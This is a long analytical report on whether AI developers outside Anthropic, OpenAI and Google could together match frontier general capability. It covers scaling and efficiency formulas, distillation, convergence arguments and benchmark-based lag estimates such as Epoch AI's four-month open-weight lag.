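# Can AI developers outside the leading labs together reach frontier-level general capability?

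## The question, the developers and the terms

General-purpose AI models are programs that can do many kinds of intellectual work, such as writing and correcting software, answering questions in law or chemistry, working through a proof and operating a computer. A frontier developer is a company whose best released model is at or near the top in general capability at a given date. In late 2026 the frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Everyone else who trains general-purpose models, from Amazon to groups of volunteers, is a non-frontier developer, whatever their size or country.

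Most AI developers outside the leading labs trail them by months. Whether these developers could together reach the same general capability matters for competition, export controls and safety rules. A safety rule that binds only three companies, for example, achieves less if others soon match their capability. "Reach" and "together" each have more than one meaning, and the answer depends on which is meant, so a ranking of developers can't fully settle the question.

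### How developers make a model

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters. Ergo, a large model that Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and often images and sound, and have it predict missing or upcoming pieces. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge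 but is not reliably useful.

In post-training, developers show the base model worked examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rewards from automatic checks have done much to produce models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing used while the model is running. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

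All of this takes compute, which means both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. The usual unit for the amount is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Running the network takes two of the six, and working out how to adjust it takes four. Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

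The compute gap is the ratio between a frontier developer's computing power and a non-frontier developer's. The gap in capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. A developer with a tenth of the compute could in principle train an equally good model if its methods were ten times as efficient.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

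The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and answers users' requests through its own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what this requires: the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full description of the network's design, and enough code to run it on any input.

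People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and most open-weight models don't. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects that weights alone do not give people what they need to study and modify a system. Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, also have restrictive licences.

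The distinction affects what other developers can do. Someone with only the weights can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose or use its outputs to teach another model, but cannot repeat the original training or see which data made the model good. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a company can retire a closed model at will, as OpenAI has done with versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers had studied.

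### Who the other developers are

The Chinese start-ups get most of the attention. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of open-weight releases, shows DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax releasing models close behind the frontier. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also train strong models, but they are large technology groups with other businesses to pay for the research. Alibaba has built a wide following for its Qwen models by publishing their weights, while ByteDance has mostly offered its Doubao models as a service.

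In the United States, several very large companies publish weights, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a Paris firm whose latest open-weight model is Mistral Large 4. Non-profits and volunteer projects work on a far smaller scale but tend to share much more of their work. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its BLOOM model with data and code, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does the same with its OLMo series.

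"Chinese", "open" and "small" are separate properties, though they are easily confused. Ergo is an open-weight model from one of the largest companies in the world. OpenAI, a frontier developer, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Mistral is neither Chinese nor large. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a widely used database of models, records country, accessibility and training compute in separate columns.

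The confusion arises because, for about two years, a chart comparing open and closed models has been very nearly a chart comparing Chinese and American ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models), found nearly the same results for Chinese open-weight models as for all open-weight models, back to the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. One can't tell from the chart alone whether a lag comes from publishing weights, a shortage of chips or a smaller budget.

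Such charts also group models by whether they are open or closed, while the question requires grouping them by developer. A closed model from a non-frontier developer is therefore counted with the leading labs' models, if it appears at all. Most of the available measurements are of open-weight models, so they serve as an imperfect proxy for non-frontier developers as a whole.

### What counts as general capability

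General-purpose capability means competence across many kinds of intellectual task, including long ones. A model can score high on a few tests without having it. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, slightly above the 75.2 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Claude scored 72.6. Amazon's set is a hidden test, which means its questions are not public, so developers cannot easily train on them.

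Attempts to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, give the most ambitious answers to the question of how broad a general capability must be. A dispute in September 2026 shows why the definition needs to be stated. After OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the reply of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

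Marcus had co-signed a definition, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to split general intelligence into ten parts, each worth 10 points out of 100. The parts include mathematics, reading and writing, vision, hearing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning and several kinds of memory. Only a full 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A model that scored 90 but could not store new long-term memories would therefore not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the standard requires parity in every part, while AI systems are stronger in some parts than in others.

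In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a similar proposal, but they would compare AI systems with a broad sample of people. They list ten faculties, including learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). They would test each with private, independently checked tasks and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. People use "human-level" for both, though they are very different achievements.

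Neither scheme yet ranks frontier and non-frontier developers against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In practice, comparisons rely on capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into a single score. The version of the Epoch Capabilities Index used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, drew on 39 benchmarks. An index is a decent guide to the breadth of a system's abilities, but only among those that people have found ways to test.

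Another difficulty is deciding what to test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the test organisers' harness (the software around a model that handles its memory and tools). Forrester reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, on the grounds that its parts are getting hard to separate. That is sensible, but it can mean comparing a polished product with a bare set of downloaded weights, in which case some of the difference comes from the harness.

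AGI is an absolute standard, while the frontier is relative. A non-frontier developer could match Anthropic while both fell short of AGI, or trail Anthropic even though both had passed it. Definitions of AGI help show how much a claim of equal *general* capability has to cover.

### "Reach" and "together"

The claim that other developers will reach the frontier can mean three things. Delayed matching means that they will later reach the level the frontier holds today. Parity, a stronger claim, means that a non-frontier model equals the best frontier model at the same moment. Independent advance means that non-frontier developers would keep raising general capability even if the frontier developers stopped or kept their new models to themselves.

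Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a steady lag of about four months for open-weight models in the first months of 2026, which supports delayed matching and counts against parity. The lag has almost no bearing on independent advance, because in all the data another developer was ahead. Followers can see which approaches worked before they spend money on them. They can also distil, but distillation requires a stronger model that already exists, so it can't by itself take anyone past the frontier. A four-month lag is therefore compatible with a group that is excellent at following and poor at leading, and also with one that is held back only by a shortage of chips and could carry on alone, more slowly.

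Parity is also hard to judge because everyone measures the frontier by released models, while companies use some models internally that outsiders never test. If the frontier developers stopped releasing their best models, the measured lag would shrink toward zero even though the real lag might be growing.

"Together" is equally ambiguous. It could mean that the group succeeds if any one of its developers does, or that the developers combine money, data or machines. They might do this through pooled training, where computers that belong to many parties train one model over the internet. Ten developers that each have a tenth of a frontier developer's compute have as much as it does in total, but that total is relevant only if they can combine it, because ten modest training runs aren't equivalent to one large one.

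Developers already cooperate to some extent without any agreement, by reading one another's papers and building on one another's published weights. The usual statistics are looser than the best-single-member reading because they take whichever open-weight model does best on each test, so they can combine scores that no single downloadable model has achieved. In Amazon's comparison, for example, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on a hidden set of software tasks, while Kimi won by 63.3 to 46.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work.

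### Looking back and looking forward

The lag is the time between when a frontier model reaches a level of capability and when a non-frontier model reaches it. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 passed several score thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to pass, so the lag for those thresholds was 4.3 months.

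This lag can be assigned to either January or September, depending on whether it is measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag for January is the age of the frontier level that the best open model matches at that point. The forward-looking lag for September is the time until somebody matches the September frontier. Policymakers mostly want today's forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it yet, just as no one in September 2024 could have known that the lag would be 4.3 months.

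*How far behind are open models?* uses the backward-looking lag for this reason. For most tests, it sets marks at every five percentage points. It measures the time between the first closed model passing a mark and the first open model passing it, and assigns that lag to the open model's release date. It labels marks that no open model has passed yet "open pending" and leaves them out of the calculation.

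Leaving out gaps that have not yet ended would bias the average if each gap were dated by the closed model's release. In December, for example, the only known gaps for closed models released in September would be those where an open model caught up within three months. Longer gaps would be missing from the average, so the recent lag would look too short. Dating each gap by the open model's release avoids this.

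This method can give a new open model a surprisingly long lag, because the model may pass several old marks at once, and every gap it closes, however long-standing, is counted at its release date. One reader asked why Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was shown as ten months behind on a test where it seemed closer to the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead takes a model's score on a single index and finds the earliest closed model with the same score, which put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both methods compare a model with earlier ones, but they can give different lags for the same model.

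Forecasting from either of them means assuming that current gaps will last about as long as the ones that recently closed. That assumption fails if the frontier developers speed up, or if the followers lose access to chips or to stronger models' outputs, and the backward-looking figure will show this only after the next open model arrives.

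## What models of scaling and diffusion predict

A simple formula converts a gap in compute into a lag in time. Suppose that every developer's training compute grows by a factor g each year, and its algorithmic efficiency by a factor e. A developer's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by its efficiency, then grows by g × e a year. A follower with R times less compute than the leader will reach the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. If that takes T years, then (g × e)ᵀ = R, and therefore

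T = ln R / ln(g × e)

If the gap is tenfold and g and e are both 3, the lag is ln 10 / ln 9 years, or about 12.6 months. Tenfold is a reasonable round number, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that everyone gets new methods at the same time and that R stays constant. None of these assumptions is quite true, and most of the theoretical dispute is about which ones fail and who benefits when they do.

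### Putting in current estimates

Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The usual estimate of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. Ho has since reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess, with post-training included, is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

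Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls once somebody has reached it, a narrower question that suits the formula better. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that set a new record for low compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line fell 16-fold a year and a weighted average fell about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and one commenter took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. Even so, the estimates suggest that 3-fold a year is low as a rate of catching up.

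| Yearly growth in compute (g) and efficiency (e) | Lag for a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a 4-month lag | Gap implied by an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3, e = 3 | 12.6 months | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| g = 5, e = 3 | 10.2 months | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| g = 5, e = 10 | 7.1 months | 3.7 | 13.6 |
| g = 5, e = 20 | 6.0 months | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| g = 5, e = 60 | 4.8 months | 6.7 | 44.8 |

The last two columns show the compute gap implied by a given lag, R = (g × e)ᵀ. With the round figures in the first row, a lag of 4 months, roughly the measured lag for open-weight models, implies a compute gap of only about a factor of 2, and a lag of 8 months implies a factor of about 4. If the real gap is a factor of 10, something must explain the difference.

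Current estimates make the puzzle smaller. With e at 10, an eight-month lag needs no special explanation, but a four-month lag still implies a gap of less than fourfold. For a tenfold gap alone to produce a four-month lag, g × e would have to be 1,000, which would require efficiency to rise 200-fold a year, the very top of Scher's range.

Copying is the most obvious possible explanation for the rest, but followers might also have better methods, or the measurements might be wrong. Lags could look too short because followers tune their models to public tests. R could look too large because a company's total compute includes experiments and serving customers, while the formula covers only the compute behind a model. That can't be the full explanation, though. Epoch AI's researchers estimate DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Ho quotes a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's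 o1. These estimates imply a tenfold gap in training compute alone, yet R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview.

A high value of e already includes some of the effect of copying. Scher deliberately kept distilled models in the data, so the compute that a follower saves by distillation counts as progress in efficiency. Anyone who puts 20 or 60 into the formula and then adds a separate allowance for distillation counts some of that saving twice.

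R can also change over time. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. The compute of a follower on a flat budget therefore grows 1.49-fold each year, while the leader's grows fivefold. If e is 10, this follower starts 10 months behind a leader with ten times its compute, and the lag grows by more than five months every year.

A general slowdown would also lengthen the lag, even if R stayed the same, because followers would take longer to make the same progress. Epoch AI expects one source of growth, longer training runs, to reach its useful limit around 2027. Without it, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and the seven-month lag would grow by a few weeks.

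### Falling costs help both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from money invested, whereas the formula starts from compute. The price of hardware determines how many calculations an investment buys, and algorithms turn those calculations into performance. Both steps become more efficient over time. They call the combined rate at which money turns into performance compute efficiency, and they describe two effects of its increase.

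The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example for language models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small model called nanochat, trained for $73, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The post roughly divides that 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data.

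The performance effect is that, as efficiency rises, a fixed budget buys more performance for rich and poor developers alike. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the others reach it, the large investor has more advanced capabilities. The access effect therefore supports the view that smaller developers can match the leaders' earlier capabilities after a delay, but the performance effect is evidence against their reaching parity.

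This conceptual model predicts the order in which developers reach a given capability, but not how long the later ones take to follow. Pilz and colleagues relax its assumptions, and most of these changes favour the leaders, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. Released weights help other developers, who can use them without paying for training.

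Tasks with a performance ceiling are an important exception. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so improving them further brings little benefit. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers narrow the gap with the leaders.

### Whether cheap and expensive models converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models as a whole behave a little like digit recognisers. They start from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For well-designed training runs they use the relation

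L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in FLOP and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times more compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. The next tenfold removes 30% of what is left, so each step costs ten times as much and achieves less.

They then compare a leader whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and cheaper hardware (1.4-fold). The gap in loss between their models grows, peaks and then shrinks toward zero. On these figures, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a state-of-the-art budget. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, it peaks after about ten years.

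The mathematics is sound, but the lag can grow even as the difference in loss shrinks. In this model, the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The meek developer therefore needs about 1.9 years to match one year of the leader's progress, so each such year adds about 11 months to the lag. The models' losses converge only because each later year of progress changes the loss so little. Whether that counts as catching up depends on how much those small differences matter.

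The same three researchers and two colleagues returned to this question a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, the gap between the two developers eventually closes. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can finish, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is an extremely slow rate.

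The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and a model fails each step with probability ε, so its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model with a 1% error rate has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and a model with a 0.5% error rate has an even chance of finishing one of 138. If both error rates fall tenfold, to 0.1% and 0.05%, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, but the difference in task length grows from 69 steps to 693.

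So a programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours will eventually find cheap and expensive models about equally good, but one who wants to delegate the longest possible job will still see a difference. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that some abilities will spread widely and others will stay concentrated. They also warn that even the gaps that eventually close will widen first, and may take a long time to close.

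General capability, in this question, includes long tasks. The convergence argument matters most for these tasks, but it is also weakest for them. It is much stronger for abilities that only require crossing a fixed threshold. Some of these are dangerous, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a known software vulnerability.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge other limits in the original paper. Their argument concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data, which have since become central to frontier models. Their empirical results were mixed. They found that models with similar prices for users had converged, but when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

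### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Both the formula and the convergence argument treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, worth as much to a small developer as to a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing recent innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10 together. An earlier estimate for all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

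The researchers then compared two designs at several sizes: the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, and the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower, better level. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the measurements imply a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text together account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

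If a method's advantage grows with compute, a follower gets the leader's full benefit only when it has as much compute as the leader had. Some of the yearly progress attributed to methods, e, then comes from larger training runs. In the extreme case where all of it does, e drops out of the formula and the lag becomes ln R / ln g, which is 17 months for a tenfold gap in compute and fivefold growth a year.

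The extreme case is unlikely, partly because measured lags are much shorter than it implies. The experiments also used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the headline figure extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. In their 2024 analysis of historical data, Ho and colleagues allowed for scale-dependent progress and judged it negligible. Ho now thinks such data are too sparse to identify it reliably, and gives the new experiments considerable weight.

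*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the alternative possibility that, because developers were scaling up, they found methods that work best at large scale. In that case, a group of developers short of chips might find methods suited to their own circumstances, and past progress would be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

Released models suggest that some developers outside the leading labs have already reached frontier-level capability, though most of their models fall below it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, shared progress and each developer's own methods on scores in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than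 small developers typically did. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Among the top-performing models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in methods brought a 7.5-fold gain. Mertens and colleagues conclude that special methods do more to improve small models than to advance the frontier. They left out reasoning models and relied on rough outside estimates of compute for several closed models, but dropping those estimates did not change the pattern.

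### Which savings actually narrow the gap

A developer short of compute can save it in many ways, but Ho points out that most of them are also available to its rivals. If both sides double their efficiency, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold, so his test is whether a source of efficiency helps poorer developers more than richer ones.

In the formula, faster shared progress raises e but leaves R unchanged, so it shortens the lag in months without narrowing the gap in effective compute at a given moment. Raising e from 3 to 10 for everyone cuts the lag from 10 months to 7, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute. A short lag can therefore result from fast progress across the field as well as from a small gap between developers.

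Ho applies the test to three routes. The first is to innovate faster than the leaders, and he concludes that this route probably favours richer developers. Testing ideas takes compute, and an idea that works only at large scale may look worthless in a small experiment. Leaders can also hire almost anyone. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Poorer developers do have some advantages. Scarcity forces them to economise, and DeepSeek has published influential methods for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning. Leaders also have more to lose by trying a risky idea on an enormous training run.

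Followers can also reproduce the leaders' innovations. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and just knowing that something works helps others decide where to put their effort. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, with little public information and perhaps half the compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of o1.

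Ho doubts that copying is worth a factor of ten. Leaders copy as well, and developers who publish everything are the easiest to copy. A follower who learned the whole recipe on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. Followers also still need to do research, since MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

The third route, distillation from the leaders' models, passes the test most clearly because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation yields several-fold savings across a broad range of abilities and far larger savings on narrow ones. It works less well for smaller student models, and leaders can restrict access to their best models.

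He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though he doesn't rule it out. He adds that leaders can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if R stayed the same.

Ho mostly asks whether each route could cover a factor of ten by itself, which is a stricter test than necessary because savings from different routes multiply. A follower can also stay close in time without closing the whole gap. If distillation saved a factor of 3, a tenfold gap would shrink to 3.3, and with g at 5 and e at 10 the lag would fall from 7.1 months to 3.7, close to the measured four months. The agreement is looser than it looks, since the estimate of 10 for e may already include some distillation. Even so, a follower can be only four months behind and still have a large disadvantage.

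### If the frontier developers stopped

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped training new models, followers would still need a time T = ln R / ln(g × e) to reach the last frontier level, with R measured at the moment of the halt. The formula still applies because T is the time to reach a fixed level, which does not depend on what the leader does next. On current estimates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach that level in about seven months if nothing else changed, and could then continue past it.

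Both g and e would also now describe only the followers. Their g depends on their budgets and access to chips. Their e combines their own research, ideas that spread from the leaders and savings from distillation. As long as the leaders kept selling access to existing models, followers could keep distilling up to the old frontier. Beyond that, they would lose both distillation and the leaders' example of which expensive ideas were worth trying. If the leaders instead carried on in secret, the followers would lose the same help while the real frontier kept moving.

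Published estimates of e don't separate these sources, so the size of the loss is a guess. If e fell from 10 to 3 while followers' compute kept growing fivefold a year, their effective compute would grow 15-fold a year instead of 50-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, their capability would grow at about 70% of its former pace.

If budgets were also flat, so that compute grew only as fast as chips improved, the pace would fall to under 40% of its former level. A harsher assumption lowers e to 1.3, roughly the yearly gain that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to core learning algorithms since 2018. With flat budgets, the pace would then be about a sixth of its former level. Progress continues in every case, but in the last one a follower tenfold behind would need three and a half years to reach the old frontier.

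How fast followers' own compute grows may therefore matter more than whether they still have a leader to copy, and the evidence on scale also suggests this. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow markedly if compute stops growing at its past rate. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers who can't run large experiments may never discover which methods work at large scale.

*Meek Models* includes a milder version of the halt, in which the leader's spending stops growing after five years. This hardly changes the gap in loss, because by then extra compute was lowering the leader's loss very little. This result again depends on measuring the gap by loss. On the same figures, the developer with $1,000 would still need more than four and a half years to reach the level the leader had when its spending levelled off.

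The formula describes one follower at a time, and a group could do better. Pooling machines would reduce R, and sharing research would raise e. The followers could also keep copying one another, so the rest would learn from the first to pass the old frontier. If that developer published its weights and methods, the others would stay close behind, but the new leader would have to pay for its own failed experiments, as the frontier developers do now.

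## Lags measured on public benchmarks

The four-month lag for open-weight models is an estimate from public benchmarks, but it could not have come from a single benchmark. Epoch AI points out that models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard test or 100% on an easy one. A test distinguishes models only while their scores are between these extremes, and models now move through that range quickly. Tracking the lag for years therefore requires combining many tests into one scale.

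### From test scores to one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

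A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

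A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. If every model does badly on a new benchmark, the benchmark gets a high difficulty and the models' capability estimates stay roughly the same. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), stresses that the method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or compute. Any lag in the results therefore comes from the scores alone.

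The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points when the index launched went with about a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it succeeds at in half of its attempts. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling, an 8-point gap means roughly a threefold difference in task length.

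### Months and points

On a chart of the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, both lines rise in steps, and the open-weight line is lower and reaches each score later. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance at a given score is the lag.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June 2026, illustrates both the vertical gap and the horizontal lag. It scores 152.7 in the figures Epoch AI published that August. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out, scores 161.3, so the vertical gap was 8.6 points. The first closed model to score above 152.7 was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, so the horizontal lag was 210 days, or just under seven months.

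However, Gemini 3 Pro leads GLM-5.2 by only 0.7 points, and the 90% interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7. If GLM-5.2 is treated as tied with Gemini 3 Pro and with the two GPT-5.2 models that followed in December, the better of which scores 154.7, the first closed model ahead of it is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A difference of two points on the index therefore shortens the lag by more than two and a half months, to a little over four months.

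Different definitions of a match also explain much of the spread in Epoch AI's own estimates. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023, or 3.5 in the detailed results, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in scores was about 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. By that rule, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

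Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. For each day, Epoch measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To judge significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index to each sample. It counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher raised the average lag to six months.

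Six months is the better estimate of how far behind open-weight models were in reaching a given level, because the 5% rule counts almost every doubtful case as a match. The rule also favours models with few test results, since a wide margin of error makes a tie easier to claim. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. The earlier figure is an average over levels of capability and the later one is an average over days, and the earlier interval easily includes four months.

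Some closed models from non-frontier developers were closer to the frontier than the best open-weight models. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, and it scores 154.6 in the August figures. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that level 118 days earlier, so Muse Spark was about four months behind by the strict rule, compared with seven months for GLM-5.2. The open-weight lag therefore overstates how far behind non-frontier developers as a whole were, at least that spring.

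### Raschka's series

The other widely used scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of new models. Its main Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index in 2026 alone, as the company dropped outdated tests and added harder ones. As a result, the blog datamager noted, the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the best models had improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to keep scores on one scale over time.

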